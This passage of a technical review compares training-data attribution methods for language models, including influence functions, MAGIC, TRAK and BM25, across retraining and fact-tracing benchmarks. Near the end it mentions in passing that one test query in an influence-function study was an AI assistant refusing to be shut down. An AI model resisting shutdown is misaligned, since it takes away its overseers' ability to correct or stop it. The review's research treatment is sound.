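Vary and colleagues also tested EK-FAC on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and it scored 0.464. This is close to an earlier result of 0.468 for the same set-up but far above the 0.257 that Quirke and colleagues found. The two experiments share a model and a type of text, but little else:

| | Quirke and colleagues | Vary and colleagues |
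|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC scores | One model (no averaging reported) | Average over ten models |
| Share of data removed | Not stated | One half |
| Retraining | 400 runs | 400 subsets, with scores based on five seeds each |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0008 | 0.00003 |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 |
| Passes through the data | 4 | 3 |
| Queries | 50 | 481 |

Averaging the attribution scores is probably the most important difference. It raised the score of influence functions by a factor of 1.5 on FashionMNIST, and the same factor would raise 0.257 to 0.39. Averaging the retrained outputs over five seeds instead of one should add about 14 per cent, given the noise ratio that Vary and colleagues measured, which would bring the score to about 0.44. The first factor comes from images and the second from a different training set-up, so the close match with 0.464 may be partly luck.

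The training settings could also matter. The learning rate in the replication was up to 27 times higher, which moves the model further from its starting point and may make its behaviour harder to predict from the final checkpoint. The share of data removed affects both how strong the signal is and how accurate it is to add up scores, and its net effect here is unknown.

The two scores therefore don't contradict each other. The 0.464 measures how well the average of ten sets of attribution scores predicts average behaviour when half the data is missing. A user with a question about one fine-tuned model should expect a score closer to 0.26.

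### Attributing many queries at once

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the compute that MAGIC needs for many queries. They treat the scores as a table with one row per query and one column per training example. An ordinary MAGIC calculation fills in one row. Because differentiation is linear, a calculation that starts from a weighted mixture of queries returns the same mixture of their rows. They can then approximate the whole table from a few well-chosen mixtures.

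MAGE and SPELL are two proposed ways of choosing the mixtures. MAGE concentrates on queries that the training data affects strongly, to reproduce the table as accurately as possible. SPELL rescales the queries so that weakly affected ones count as much as the others, because an average LDS gives every query the same weight.

The language experiment used a model with 92 million parameters, pretrained on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,048 passages of 512 tokens each and measured the loss on the single token after each test passage. They retrained 300 models with the seed held fixed, leaving out random sets of 1 or 5 per cent of the passages, and averaged the results over four versions of the experiment.

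With a separate calculation for each of 500 queries, MAGIC scored 0.995 at 1 per cent and 0.996 at 5 per cent. SPELL scored 0.39 with 50 calculations and about 0.55 with 100, compared with 0.32 and 0.45 for random mixtures at 1 per cent. Even with 100 calculations, a fifth as many as MAGIC used, SPELL scored little more than half as high as MAGIC.

The full version needs three to five training runs per query, so 500 queries can take 1,500 to 2,500 runs, several times as many as the 300 retrained models used to check the answers.

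Chen and colleagues also tested image classifiers. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, exact MAGIC scored 0.91 at 1 per cent and 0.78 at 5 per cent, well below its scores on the language model. The gap probably comes from how the models were trained rather than from the type of data. The language model started from pretrained parameters and took only 256 steps with a very low learning rate, while the image classifier started from random parameters and took 2,000 steps. When fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, the combined effect of its training examples is close to the sum of their individual effects.

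The average scores also hide large differences between queries. On TinyStories, the quarter of queries with the largest influence scores held 77 per cent of the total squared influence. In a test with 600 queries and 300 calculations, MAGE scored 1.00 on this quarter but 0.43 on the quarter with the smallest influence scores. SPELL scored 0.86 and 0.69, and exact MAGIC was nearly perfect on both. MAGE would be a better choice than SPELL for someone interested only in strongly affected queries, despite its lower average. The size of a query's gradient predicts almost perfectly which group it belongs to, so a user can identify the group before running either method.

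### Replacing the Hessian with random sampling

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid both the Hessian and the backward calculation through training. Their method starts at the trained parameters and takes many small training steps with random noise added, while a restoring force keeps the parameters near the starting point. Along the way it records the losses on the training examples and the queries. The score is the negative covariance of the two losses:

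$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,q)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z;\theta),\,L(q;\theta)\big).$$

If the losses on a training example and a query tend to rise and fall together, giving the example more weight should lower the loss on the query. For models with a well-behaved Hessian, the leading term of this score is the ordinary influence function.

One advantage is that the method can score every pair of tokens at once. In Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, it linked "She" with the French "elle", and the digit 3 with the word "three". These links don't show that removing one text from the training data would change the model's predictions on the other, even though they look convincing.

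Retraining is a better test, and Kreer and colleagues report that their method predicts its results as well as the best classical influence functions do. They also report that the method's LDS is stable across a wide range of settings, which is useful because, as they acknowledge, there is no rigorous way yet to choose the amount of noise or the strength of the restoring force.

### The scores side by side

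The table collects the retraining results for which the removal fraction or the number of retrained models is known.

| Method | Model and data | Removed | Retraining | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK (Park and colleagues) | BERT, QNLI | Half | 100 subsets, 5 seeds | Higher than earlier methods for the same compute |
| SOURCE (Bae and colleagues) | BERT, SST-2, QNLI and RTE | Half | 100 subsets, 5 seeds | Highest of five methods |
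| SOURCE (Bae and colleagues) | GPT-2, WikiText-2 | Half | 100 subsets, 5 seeds | Highest of four methods |
| EK-FAC, ten models (Vary and colleagues) | GPT-2, WikiText-2 | Half | 400 subsets, 5 seeds | 0.464 |
| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Gemma-2B, instructions | 1% | Not stated | 0.97 |
| MAGIC (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, WikiText | Not stated | 400 runs | 0.983 |
| SOURCE (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, WikiText | Not stated | 400 runs | 0.387 |
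| EK-FAC (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, WikiText | Not stated | 400 runs | 0.257 |
| TrackStar (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, WikiText | Not stated | 400 runs | 0.184 |
| MAGIC (Chen and colleagues) | 92M model, TinyStories | 1%; 5% | 300 subsets, fixed seed | 0.995; 0.996 |
| SPELL, 50 calculations (Chen and colleagues) | 92M model, TinyStories | 1%; 5% | 300 subsets, fixed seed | 0.393; 0.395 |
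| SPELL, 100 calculations (Chen and colleagues) | 92M model, TinyStories | 1%; 5% | 300 subsets, fixed seed | 0.545; 0.549 |

Only rows from the same experiment are directly comparable. For example, SPELL's 0.39 on TinyStories and SOURCE's 0.39 on GPT-2 don't show that the two methods are equally accurate, because the models, queries and removals all differ.

### Larger models

Software can now compute attribution scores for models far larger than any in the table. Liu and colleagues ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four high-end GPUs. On average, their library processed data 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative. They also report a good balance between accuracy and compute across models of different sizes. The main obstacle to an LDS test at this scale is still the compute needed for retraining, which faster attribution does not reduce.

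Quirke and colleagues ran a smaller check on Deep Ignorance 7B, whose developers had filtered material related to biological weapons out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of biosecurity-related texts, and then used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on a set of multiple-choice biosecurity questions.

To test the scores, they retrained the model without the 10 per cent of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most helpful, and again without a random 10 per cent. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062 after the targeted removal and by 0.003 after the random one. The tokens that MAGIC ranked highest therefore seem to have mattered, in a model more than three times the size of Gemma-2B.

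The result is much less detailed than an LDS because it tests only the top of the ranking, for one combined query. Quirke and colleagues describe the targeted effect as 21 times larger, but that ratio depends heavily on the very small effect of random removal. If random removal had raised the loss by 0.006, the ratio would have been about 10. The absolute effect was also modest. Targeted removal raised the loss by 0.062, which means the typical probability of the correct text fell by about 6 per cent.

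A random 10 per cent is also an easy baseline to beat, because it contains many tokens unrelated to biology. Removing the same number of tokens from the passages that BM25 ranks closest to the questions would have been a harder baseline.

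## Why does plain text search beat attribution methods on some fact-tracing tests?

On several benchmarks, BM25 finds the documents that state a fact far more reliably than TRAK, EK-FAC and other gradient methods, even though it doesn't use the model. On at least one benchmark, most gradient methods find more of these documents than BM25 does. Much of this difference comes from the benchmarks. BM25 does well when the query shares rare words with the documents labelled as correct, which are often not the ones the model learned the answer from. Part of it comes from the methods, because standard gradient scores give little weight to words the model has already learned to predict.

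Fact tracing is usually measured by mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and recall. A method that reliably finds one source for a fact but misses the rest can have a high MRR and mediocre recall. For example, if a fact has three documents labelled as correct and a method ranks them 1st, 30th and 90th, the reciprocal rank is 1 but Recall@50 is two thirds.

### The FTRACE-TREX benchmark

Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE-TREX in 2022, and several later papers reuse it. The training texts are excerpts from DBpedia abstracts, which are short encyclopedia summaries, and each comes with a list of the facts it expresses. Each query is a sentence that expresses one fact. The training texts and queries both have a blank in place of a subject or object, as in "__ is the capital of France".

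The experimenter fine-tunes a pretrained model to fill in blanks in the training texts. The test uses only "novel facts", the queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Akyürek and colleagues reasoned that the model must have learned each of these facts from the training texts that state it, so they labelled those texts as the correct sources. For each novel fact, an attribution method ranks the labelled sources together with 300 other training examples.

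Park and colleagues followed this procedure with mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. BM25 had an MRR of 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

They then retrained the model to check whether the labelled sources mattered. They picked 50 novel facts and made three reduced training sets. The first left out the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, 17,914 in total. The second left out BM25's top 500 for each fact, 18,146 in total, and the third left out all 10,780 labelled sources. Each set left out at most 1.2 per cent of the training data.

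Removing TRAK's picks lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by 34 percentage points. For the other two removals, the paper's text and bar chart disagree. The text gives a drop of 10 points for BM25's picks and 12 for the labelled sources, while the chart shows 12 and 16.5. On either set of numbers, the models still answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly after the removal of every labelled source, the texts that were supposed to have taught them the answers.

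Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's low retrieval score was an artefact of the benchmark and not a flaw in TRAK. They suggest three reasons why the labels might be wrong about causes:

- Some labels may simply be errors, although errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.
- A model may combine facts. It can work out which country has the largest pyramid from one text that puts the pyramid in Giza and another that puts Giza in Egypt, and neither text would carry the right label.
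- A model may learn a pattern of wording. "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it to call someone from Korea "Korean".

Another possibility is that mT5 had already learned some of these facts in pretraining, and fine-tuning taught it how to fill in the blank.

The evidence against the labels is even stronger than it appears from the published numbers. Park and colleagues measured every drop from 100 per cent, because the original fine-tuned model had answered all 50 queries correctly. A model trained on the same data with a new seed would get some of them wrong. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* repeated the test in 2026 with its own 50 facts and found that models retrained with nothing removed answered only 86 per cent of them correctly on average. If the same was true in 2023, about 14 points of every drop were not caused by the missing data. Removing the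 labelled sources or BM25's picks would then have had almost no effect on accuracy, and removing TRAK's picks would have lowered it by about 20 points instead of 34.

### Altered facts in DATE-LM

Jiao and colleagues argue that FTRACE-TREX favours text search because its labelled sources closely resemble the queries. Their DATE-LM benchmark includes a task meant to remove that advantage by teaching the model consistent falsehoods.

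They started from a collection of simple factual questions and chose 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada, Microsoft and Google, or NATO and FIFA. In half of the training examples whose answer was the first member of a pair, they changed the answer to the second. For example, they changed the country where the cheese caciocavallo was created from Italy to Canada. They also added 3,000 unrelated facts, which brought the training set to 5,473 examples.

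The queries are held-out questions to which the fine-tuned model consistently gives the false answer. For example, it might complete "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". The correct sources are the training examples with the same alteration, which are usually about other subjects. BM25 can match the word "Canada", but matching the name "Pietro Ferrero" helps little. The task tests whether a method can trace a pattern that the model has generalised, rather than find a text that states a fact.

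Most gradient methods found more of the altered examples than BM25 did. On the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, BM25 had a Recall@50 of 0.305, while the five gradient methods scored between 0.465 and 0.500. Their advantage was less clear on MRR, where BM25 scored 0.771 and three of the gradient methods scored a few thousandths lower.

Jiao and colleagues also ran the same methods on a reduced version of FTRACE-TREX with 6,708 training examples, so only the dataset changes. The table shows results on both tasks for Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient cosine is the similarity between gradients scaled to equal length, and LESS is a related method designed for choosing fine-tuning data. The retraining columns show how often the model still gave the traced answer after they removed the ten highest-ranked examples (ten per entity in the altered-fact task) and retrained it. Lower rates are better.

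| Method | FTRACE-TREX: Recall@50 | FTRACE-TREX: answers left | Altered facts: Recall@50 | Altered facts: answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.866 | 39.3% | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.370 | 40.0% | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.257 | Not reported | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.036 | 29.3% | 0.491 | 23.0% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.013 | Not reported | 0.226 | 32.5% |

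BM25 fell from first place to fourth when the dataset changed. Gradient methods generally had an advantage, but the gradient dot product was worse than BM25 even on the altered facts.

Representation similarity and gradient cosine have almost the same Recall@50 on the altered facts, at 0.625 and 0.626. But when the model was retrained without the ten examples per entity that representation similarity ranked highest, it still gave the false answer 20 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when gradient cosine was used to choose the ten. Each entity had about 62 altered examples on average, so two methods can find equally many of them and still rank different ones in the top ten.

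On FTRACE-TREX, LESS placed almost none of the labelled sources in its first 50 results, but removing its top ten did more damage than removing BM25's top ten. This agrees with the 2023 finding that the labelled sources are mostly not the important ones. Jiao and colleagues report no control retrained without removals, so we can tell from their percentages which removals did more damage, but not how much damage any one method did.

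### Invented facts under controlled conditions

FTRACE-TREX and DATE-LM differ in their models, their texts and the kind of answer they trace, so it is hard to tell why a method fails on one and not the other. In October 2026, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which changes one property of the dataset at a time. All of its facts are invented, so the model cannot have learned them in pretraining.

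In the first task, Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, learns functions that each return one fixed value, such as f7, which returns v7 for every input. Both names are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. Another language model wrote up to 50 documents about each function in seven styles, including tutorials, test suites and cheat sheets. A query such as "The output of f7(67) is" uses an input and a phrase that the experimenters kept out of all these documents.

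The second task teaches rules for sorting objects. A suitcase might go to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The queries name a different kind of luggage with a new combination of properties, so the model has to apply the rule.

For the function task, the experimenters also made a version with one lexical distractor for every real document. Each distractor is a single line in the format of the query, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7", that ends in the right answer but concerns another function. Models trained with distractors answered between 78 and 99 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the number of documents per fact. Models trained without distractors answered every question correctly when there were at least five documents per fact. The distractors as a group therefore didn't help the model, which supports counting them as errors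 when an attribution method retrieves them.

Each dataset in the main comparison covers 50 facts. The measure is Recall@$N$, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that rank in the top $N$. The table shows the results for the methods' standard scores.

| Method | Functions, 1 document per fact | Functions, 50 per fact | Functions, 50 per fact, with distractors | Sorting rules, 50 per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
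| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRAK, wider projection | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| SOURCE | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents grows. About half of that fall seems to come from compression. The standard version reduces a gradient of 130 million numbers to 4,000, while a version that keeps about 127,000 still finds half of the documents.

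Other things also changed as redundancy increased. The experimenters kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50. The pool of documents to search also grew from 50 to 2,500, although random guessing would have had a recall of 0.02 throughout. Doubling the number of facts from 50 to 100, with ten documents each, hurt most methods less than increasing redundancy did, but EK-FAC's recall on the function task dropped from 0.67 to 0.22.

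BM25 gets near-perfect results because every document about f7 contains the token f7, and so does the query. The sorting rules are also open to word matching, because each rule uses its own set of property words. Distractors copy the wording of the query but not the name of the function, so BM25 loses little. With 5,000 documents, BM25 took about six seconds on an ordinary processor, while one job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took 39 hours on a high-end GPU.

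This benchmark is so easy for BM25 that it can't show whether text search would work without such clues. But gradient methods still miss documents that must have taught the model the fact, since no other document could have done so. Label errors are a less plausible explanation for these misses than for those on FTRACE-TREX.

### Why well-learned words get small scores

Language models train on cross-entropy, the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The log-odds version of this loss is $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Differentiating each with respect to the parameters gives

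$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad
\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)=-\frac{\nabla p}{p}-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The first is $(1-p)$ times the second:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

For any one token, the cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The cross-entropy gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. A well-learned token with $p=0.99$ therefore gets a fiftieth of the weight of one with $p=0.5$. After fine-tuning, the token that states the fact is often one of the best learned in the document.

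Averaging over the document makes this worse. Suppose a document has 200 tokens. The token that states the fact has $p=0.99$ and would score 10 with log-odds gradients. The other 199 have $p=0.5$ and would score 0.01 each. With cross-entropy, the fact token contributes $0.01\times10=0.1$, while the others together contribute $199\times0.5\times0.01\approx1.0$, so the document's rank depends mostly on text that has little to do with the query. With log-odds gradients, the fact token contributes 10 and the others together contribute about 2.

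The experimenters therefore switched to computing the gradients of the training documents with the log-odds loss and scoring each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. This table gives the average recall over datasets with different numbers of documents per fact.

| Method and task | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top 10 | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top 10 |
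|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient dot product, with distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Gradient dot product, sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, functions | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, with distractors | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, sorting rules | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Averaged over all the datasets, making both changes raised the recall of six methods by between 35 points (TrackStar) and 72 points (the gradient dot product). TRAK isn't one of the six. Its standard compression mixes the whole gradient together, which leaves no separate score for each token. Making only the switch to log-odds left its recall at 0.07 with 50 documents per fact.

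The distractor results partly reflect document length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so dividing by length favours the distractor. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised the recall of the gradient dot product from 0.05 to 0.85. A method that fails this version of the task may therefore be failing because of document length, not because the distractors' wording resembles the query.

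TRAK has a further problem with distractors, because its formula multiplies each document's score by an explicit $1-p$, averaged over the document. In the trained models, this factor was between 0.17 and 0.20 for distractors and below 0.01 for the real documents, which the models had memorised. This factor alone therefore raised distractors' scores by roughly 20 to 30 times relative to those of the real documents.

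Whether the factor $1-p$ is a mistake depends on what the score is supposed to predict. In the earlier example of 50 documents that state one fact, a tiny score for each document correctly predicts the effect of leaving out that document alone. But such scores are poorly suited to finding all 50. The gradient on a well-learned token at the end of training is also a poor measure of how much the model learned from that token earlier, when $p$ was still low.

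Park and colleagues got the opposite result on images, where dropping the same factor from TRAK lowered the LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.499 to 0.391. The two findings are compatible because recall, unlike the LDS, depends only on the top of the ranking. The 2026 experiments did not measure an LDS for log-odds scores on language, so the change has been shown to help only with finding sources and targeted removal.

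### FTRACE-TREX with the new scores

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* repeated the removal test on FTRACE-TREX to find out whether log-odds gradients help outside invented data. The researchers fine-tuned mT5-small on the full 1.56 million examples and selected 50 novel facts with 11,522 labelled sources in total. For each method, they removed 11,522 examples, taking the next-ranked example for each fact in turn. They retrained the model with eight seeds for each gradient method and three for BM25 and the labelled sources, and measured each drop against models retrained with nothing removed.

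| Examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on related facts (points) | Share of labelled sources removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, standard | 8 | 4.2 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 11.7 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, standard | 30 | 10.9 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 | 15.3 | 27% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top 10 tokens | 46 | 13.9 | 28% |
| Gradient dot product, standard | 7 | 3.1 | 8% |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 22 | 8.4 | 17% |
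| Gradient dot product, log-odds, top 10 tokens | 23 | 7.7 | 18% |
| BM25 | 15 | 2.4 | 76% |
| All labelled sources | 9 | 1.1 | 100% |

Log-odds gradients increased the damage for every method, by nearly five times for TRAK. Scoring only the top ten tokens made little difference here. The training texts are single sentences, so there may be less background to remove.

Removing every labelled source lowered the score by only 9 points. Removing the examples EK-FAC picked, which included about a quarter of those sources, lowered it by five times as much. This confirms, with a proper control, that the model depends mostly on training examples other than the labelled sources.

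Removing the examples picked with log-odds gradients also lowered accuracy on related facts, meaning other novel facts of the same type, such as the birthplaces of other people. Accuracy on these fell by 8 to 15 points, while accuracy on unrelated types of fact moved by at most 4. The model therefore seems to learn how to answer a whole type of question from some of the highest-ranked examples, much as the Bulgarian and Korean example suggested. Accuracy on the 50 chosen facts still fell about three times as much as on the related facts, so the methods were not only finding examples that help with a whole type of question.

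A user who asks where the model learned that a certain politician was born in Lyon might be puzzled to receive passages about other people's birthplaces. Those passages could still have done more to cause the answer than the politician's own biography did.

### Why did standard TRAK do so little damage?

Removing the examples TRAK selected lowered performance by 34 points in a 2023 test and by 8 in a 2026 test that used the same model and training data. In the newer test, standard TRAK did no better than BM25. This weakens the claim that TRAK, as published, finds the examples that matter, but it doesn't show that the labels are reliable.

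The control probably accounts for about 14 of the 26 points between the two results. Subtracting those 14 points leaves a drop of about 20 points, compared with 8.

The newer test also removed about a third fewer examples. This is unlikely to matter much, because TRAK's drop did not grow with the number removed. It was 9 points after 2,000 removals, 10 after 5,000 and 8 after 11,522. The two tests also used different sets of 50 facts, which could shift the result by several points. The newer test ignored the formatting tokens around each answer when computing scores.

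The most interesting difference is that Park and colleagues averaged TRAK over ten models trained on random subsets of the data, while the newer test used one model trained on everything. Averaging reduces noise, but it may also have weakened the effect of the factor $1-p$. Suppose a model gives a training answer a probability of 0.99 if it trained on that example and 0.40 if it did not. For a single model that saw the example, the factor is 0.01. Averaged over ten models, five of which saw it, the factor is $(0.01+0.60)/2\approx0.31$, about 30 times as large. The ensemble would then have ranked many important examples higher than a single model does.

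This explanation fits the jump from 8 to 40 points when the experimenters dropped the factor, but they did not run the ensemble, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, single-model TRAK is a poor choice for a model that has memorised its training data unless the user removes the factor.

### Fabricated articles and disguised questions

Text search depends on the wording of the question as well as on the documents. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested this with FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and things. They continued pretraining nine language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on the articles and several rewritten versions of them. They then asked the models short questions about the articles and tried to trace each answer to its source.

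Paraphrases of an article count as correct sources. The benchmark also has "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, name and style but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. A method that matches only on topic will rank these highly. Li and colleagues asked each question plainly and in four disguised forms. They swapped its content words for unrelated ones, put it inside a role-play, surrounded it with irrelevant text, or asked it indirectly.

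They compared eleven retrieval baselines, most of which measure similarity of meaning between texts. They scored each by Recall@10, here the share of questions with at least one correct source in the first ten results. Even the best baseline for each model and question type found a source for only 56 per cent of plain questions and 12 per cent of indirect ones. The average over all five question types was 37 per cent.

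A ranking model trained on labelled pairs of answers and sources reached 52 per cent on average, using features that included the language model's internal activations. It beat the best baseline in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type. However, it learned from thousands of known sources, which someone investigating an ordinary language model wouldn't have.

FakeWiki can't show whether text search is better than attribution, because Li and colleagues tested neither BM25 nor any gradient method. They also didn't retrain the models without the sources they found, and they caution that a high rank is evidence of support, not proof of cause. Their results do show how much a retrieval score can depend on how someone phrases the question. FTRACE-TREX and the Controlled Attribution Benchmark both use plain questions that name their subject.

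### Which differences explain the conflicting rankings?

The best explanation for BM25's wins in retrieval is that queries and their correct sources share rare words. BM25 had a recall of 0.87 on FTRACE-TREX but 0.31 on DATE-LM's altered facts, with the same language model and competing methods in both tests. The correct sources name the subject of the query in FTRACE-TREX, but usually don't in DATE-LM's altered facts. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark also fits this explanation, because each invented function has a unique name that appears in every correct document. BM25 also had the best retrieval scores in TrackStar's fact-tracing tests at pretraining scale.

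Which texts a test counts as correct sources matters almost as much. FTRACE-TREX labels texts that state the fact, while DATE-LM labels texts that share the alteration the model has picked up. BM25 is good at finding texts that state the fact, but on FTRACE-TREX those texts had little effect on the model. In the retraining tests, BM25's advantage shrank or disappeared. EK-FAC, even with its standard scores, and LESS both did more damage than BM25, while standard TRAK did so in only one of the two tests.

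However, flawed labels can't explain the gradient methods' failures on invented facts, because the standard scores missed documents that were the only possible source. The loss and the averaging explain most of the failure on the function task but less of it on the sorting rules, where EK-FAC reached a recall of only 0.55 with both changes and no other gradient method exceeded 0.35.

One possible reason is that all 50 rules share the same two answers, Cedar and Birch, so documents about one rule may also help the model answer questions about another. Retraining without the documents for a single rule, and then without the documents EK-FAC ranks highest for it, would show whether the method or the label is wrong, but the experimenters ran their removal test only on FTRACE-TREX.

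## What can be checked when the model is too large to retrain?

For models with billions of parameters, researchers test attribution in ways that take far less compute than repeated pretraining. They compare the scores with the solution to a related optimisation problem, train the finished model a little further on the documents a method retrieved, or use small models in place of large ones. These checks can expose a poor method, but none measures the effect of pretraining the large model again without some of its data. GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, seems to be the largest language model that researchers have retrained from scratch to test attribution scores directly, and they trained it on about 119 million tokens of text.

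### Checking the calculation instead of the outcome

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why influence functions often disagree with retraining in neural networks. They split the disagreement into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Influence functions describe small changes around the trained parameters, while retraining starts from the initial parameters and may reach a different solution.
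- **Damping.** The term that keeps the inverse curvature stable also penalises any movement away from the trained parameters.
- **Incomplete training.** If the original run stopped early, further training changes the model even when no data is missing.
- **Linearisation.** The formula follows a straight line, while the true response may curve.
- **Approximate solving.** Practical methods only estimate the inverse curvature.

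Damping, incomplete training and the starting point caused most of the disagreement on every task tested. In most networks, the errors from linearisation and approximate solving were at least ten times smaller.

They therefore proposed a different target for influence functions, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(h(x_i;\theta),\,h(x_i;\hat\theta)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2 .$$

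$h(x_i;\theta)$ is the network's prediction for training input $x_i$, and $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters. The first term penalises changes to the model's existing predictions, using a Bregman divergence $D_i$, a measure of distance derived from the loss. With cross-entropy, this is equivalent to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real labels. The second term removes the influence of example $z$, and the third is the damping penalty.

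Without the middle term, the trained parameters would already be the best solution, even if training had stopped early. The curvature of the remaining terms at that point is $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation to the Hessian that never curves downwards. To first order, removing $z$ therefore changes the query output by

$$\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta f(q;\hat\theta)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z;\hat\theta).$$

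This is the ordinary influence formula with $G+\lambda I$ in place of $H$, and EK-FAC is a way of approximating it.

A small example shows why this target can be reasonable. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, the loss on an example with value $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, and 100 training values average 5. Full training would end at $\theta = 5$, but the run stops early at 4. If we remove an example with value 14 and continue training until the loss stops falling, $\theta$ rises to 4.91. The extra training alone would have raised $\theta$ to 5, so the removal accounts for a change of −0.09. The PBRF without damping moves $\theta$ from 4 to 3.90, a change of −0.10, and the influence formula also gives −0.10.

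In neural networks, however, the PBRF and retraining can give very different results. Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST and removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. They then computed the rank correlation between the predicted change in test loss and each of three references.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
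| Small fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, the rank correlation between two unrelated lists is typically within about 0.23 of zero, so the first column is what we'd expect if influence functions couldn't predict the results of retraining. But as in other tests that remove one example at a time, the signal is so weak that even a good method could score near zero. Influence functions do better when large parts of the data are removed. For example, EK-FAC has an LDS of 0.26 to 0.46 on fine-tuned GPT-2.

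The only language model in the 2022 experiments was a two-layer transformer trained for ten epochs on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. Incomplete training was the largest source of disagreement for that model. The same may be true of large language models, since developers usually stop pretraining before the loss reaches a minimum.

Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need the exact result of retraining. This is a reasonable defence for someone examining an existing model, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how the next model would behave without a particular collection of books. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, also presents the PBRF as a response to the original influence formula's poor performance in practice.

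### EK-FAC on a language model with 810 million parameters

The best-known use of this check is by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023). In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they applied EK-FAC to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They validated EK-FAC against the PBRF because they considered retraining too expensive and a poor match for what influence functions approximate.

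"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" reports a test on a model with 810 million parameters and five queries, one of which was an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For each query, it compares scores from EK-FAC, LiSSA and a plain gradient dot product with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, an older method that solves for the inverse curvature step by step and takes far longer when there are many queries. Both agreed with it better than the gradient dot product, which makes no curvature correction, so the correction does improve agreement with the PBRF.

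Grosse and colleagues could solve the PBRF optimisation problem accurately for small networks, but for the language model they approximated the solution with many training steps. Some of the remaining disagreement could therefore come from that approximation and not from EK-FAC.

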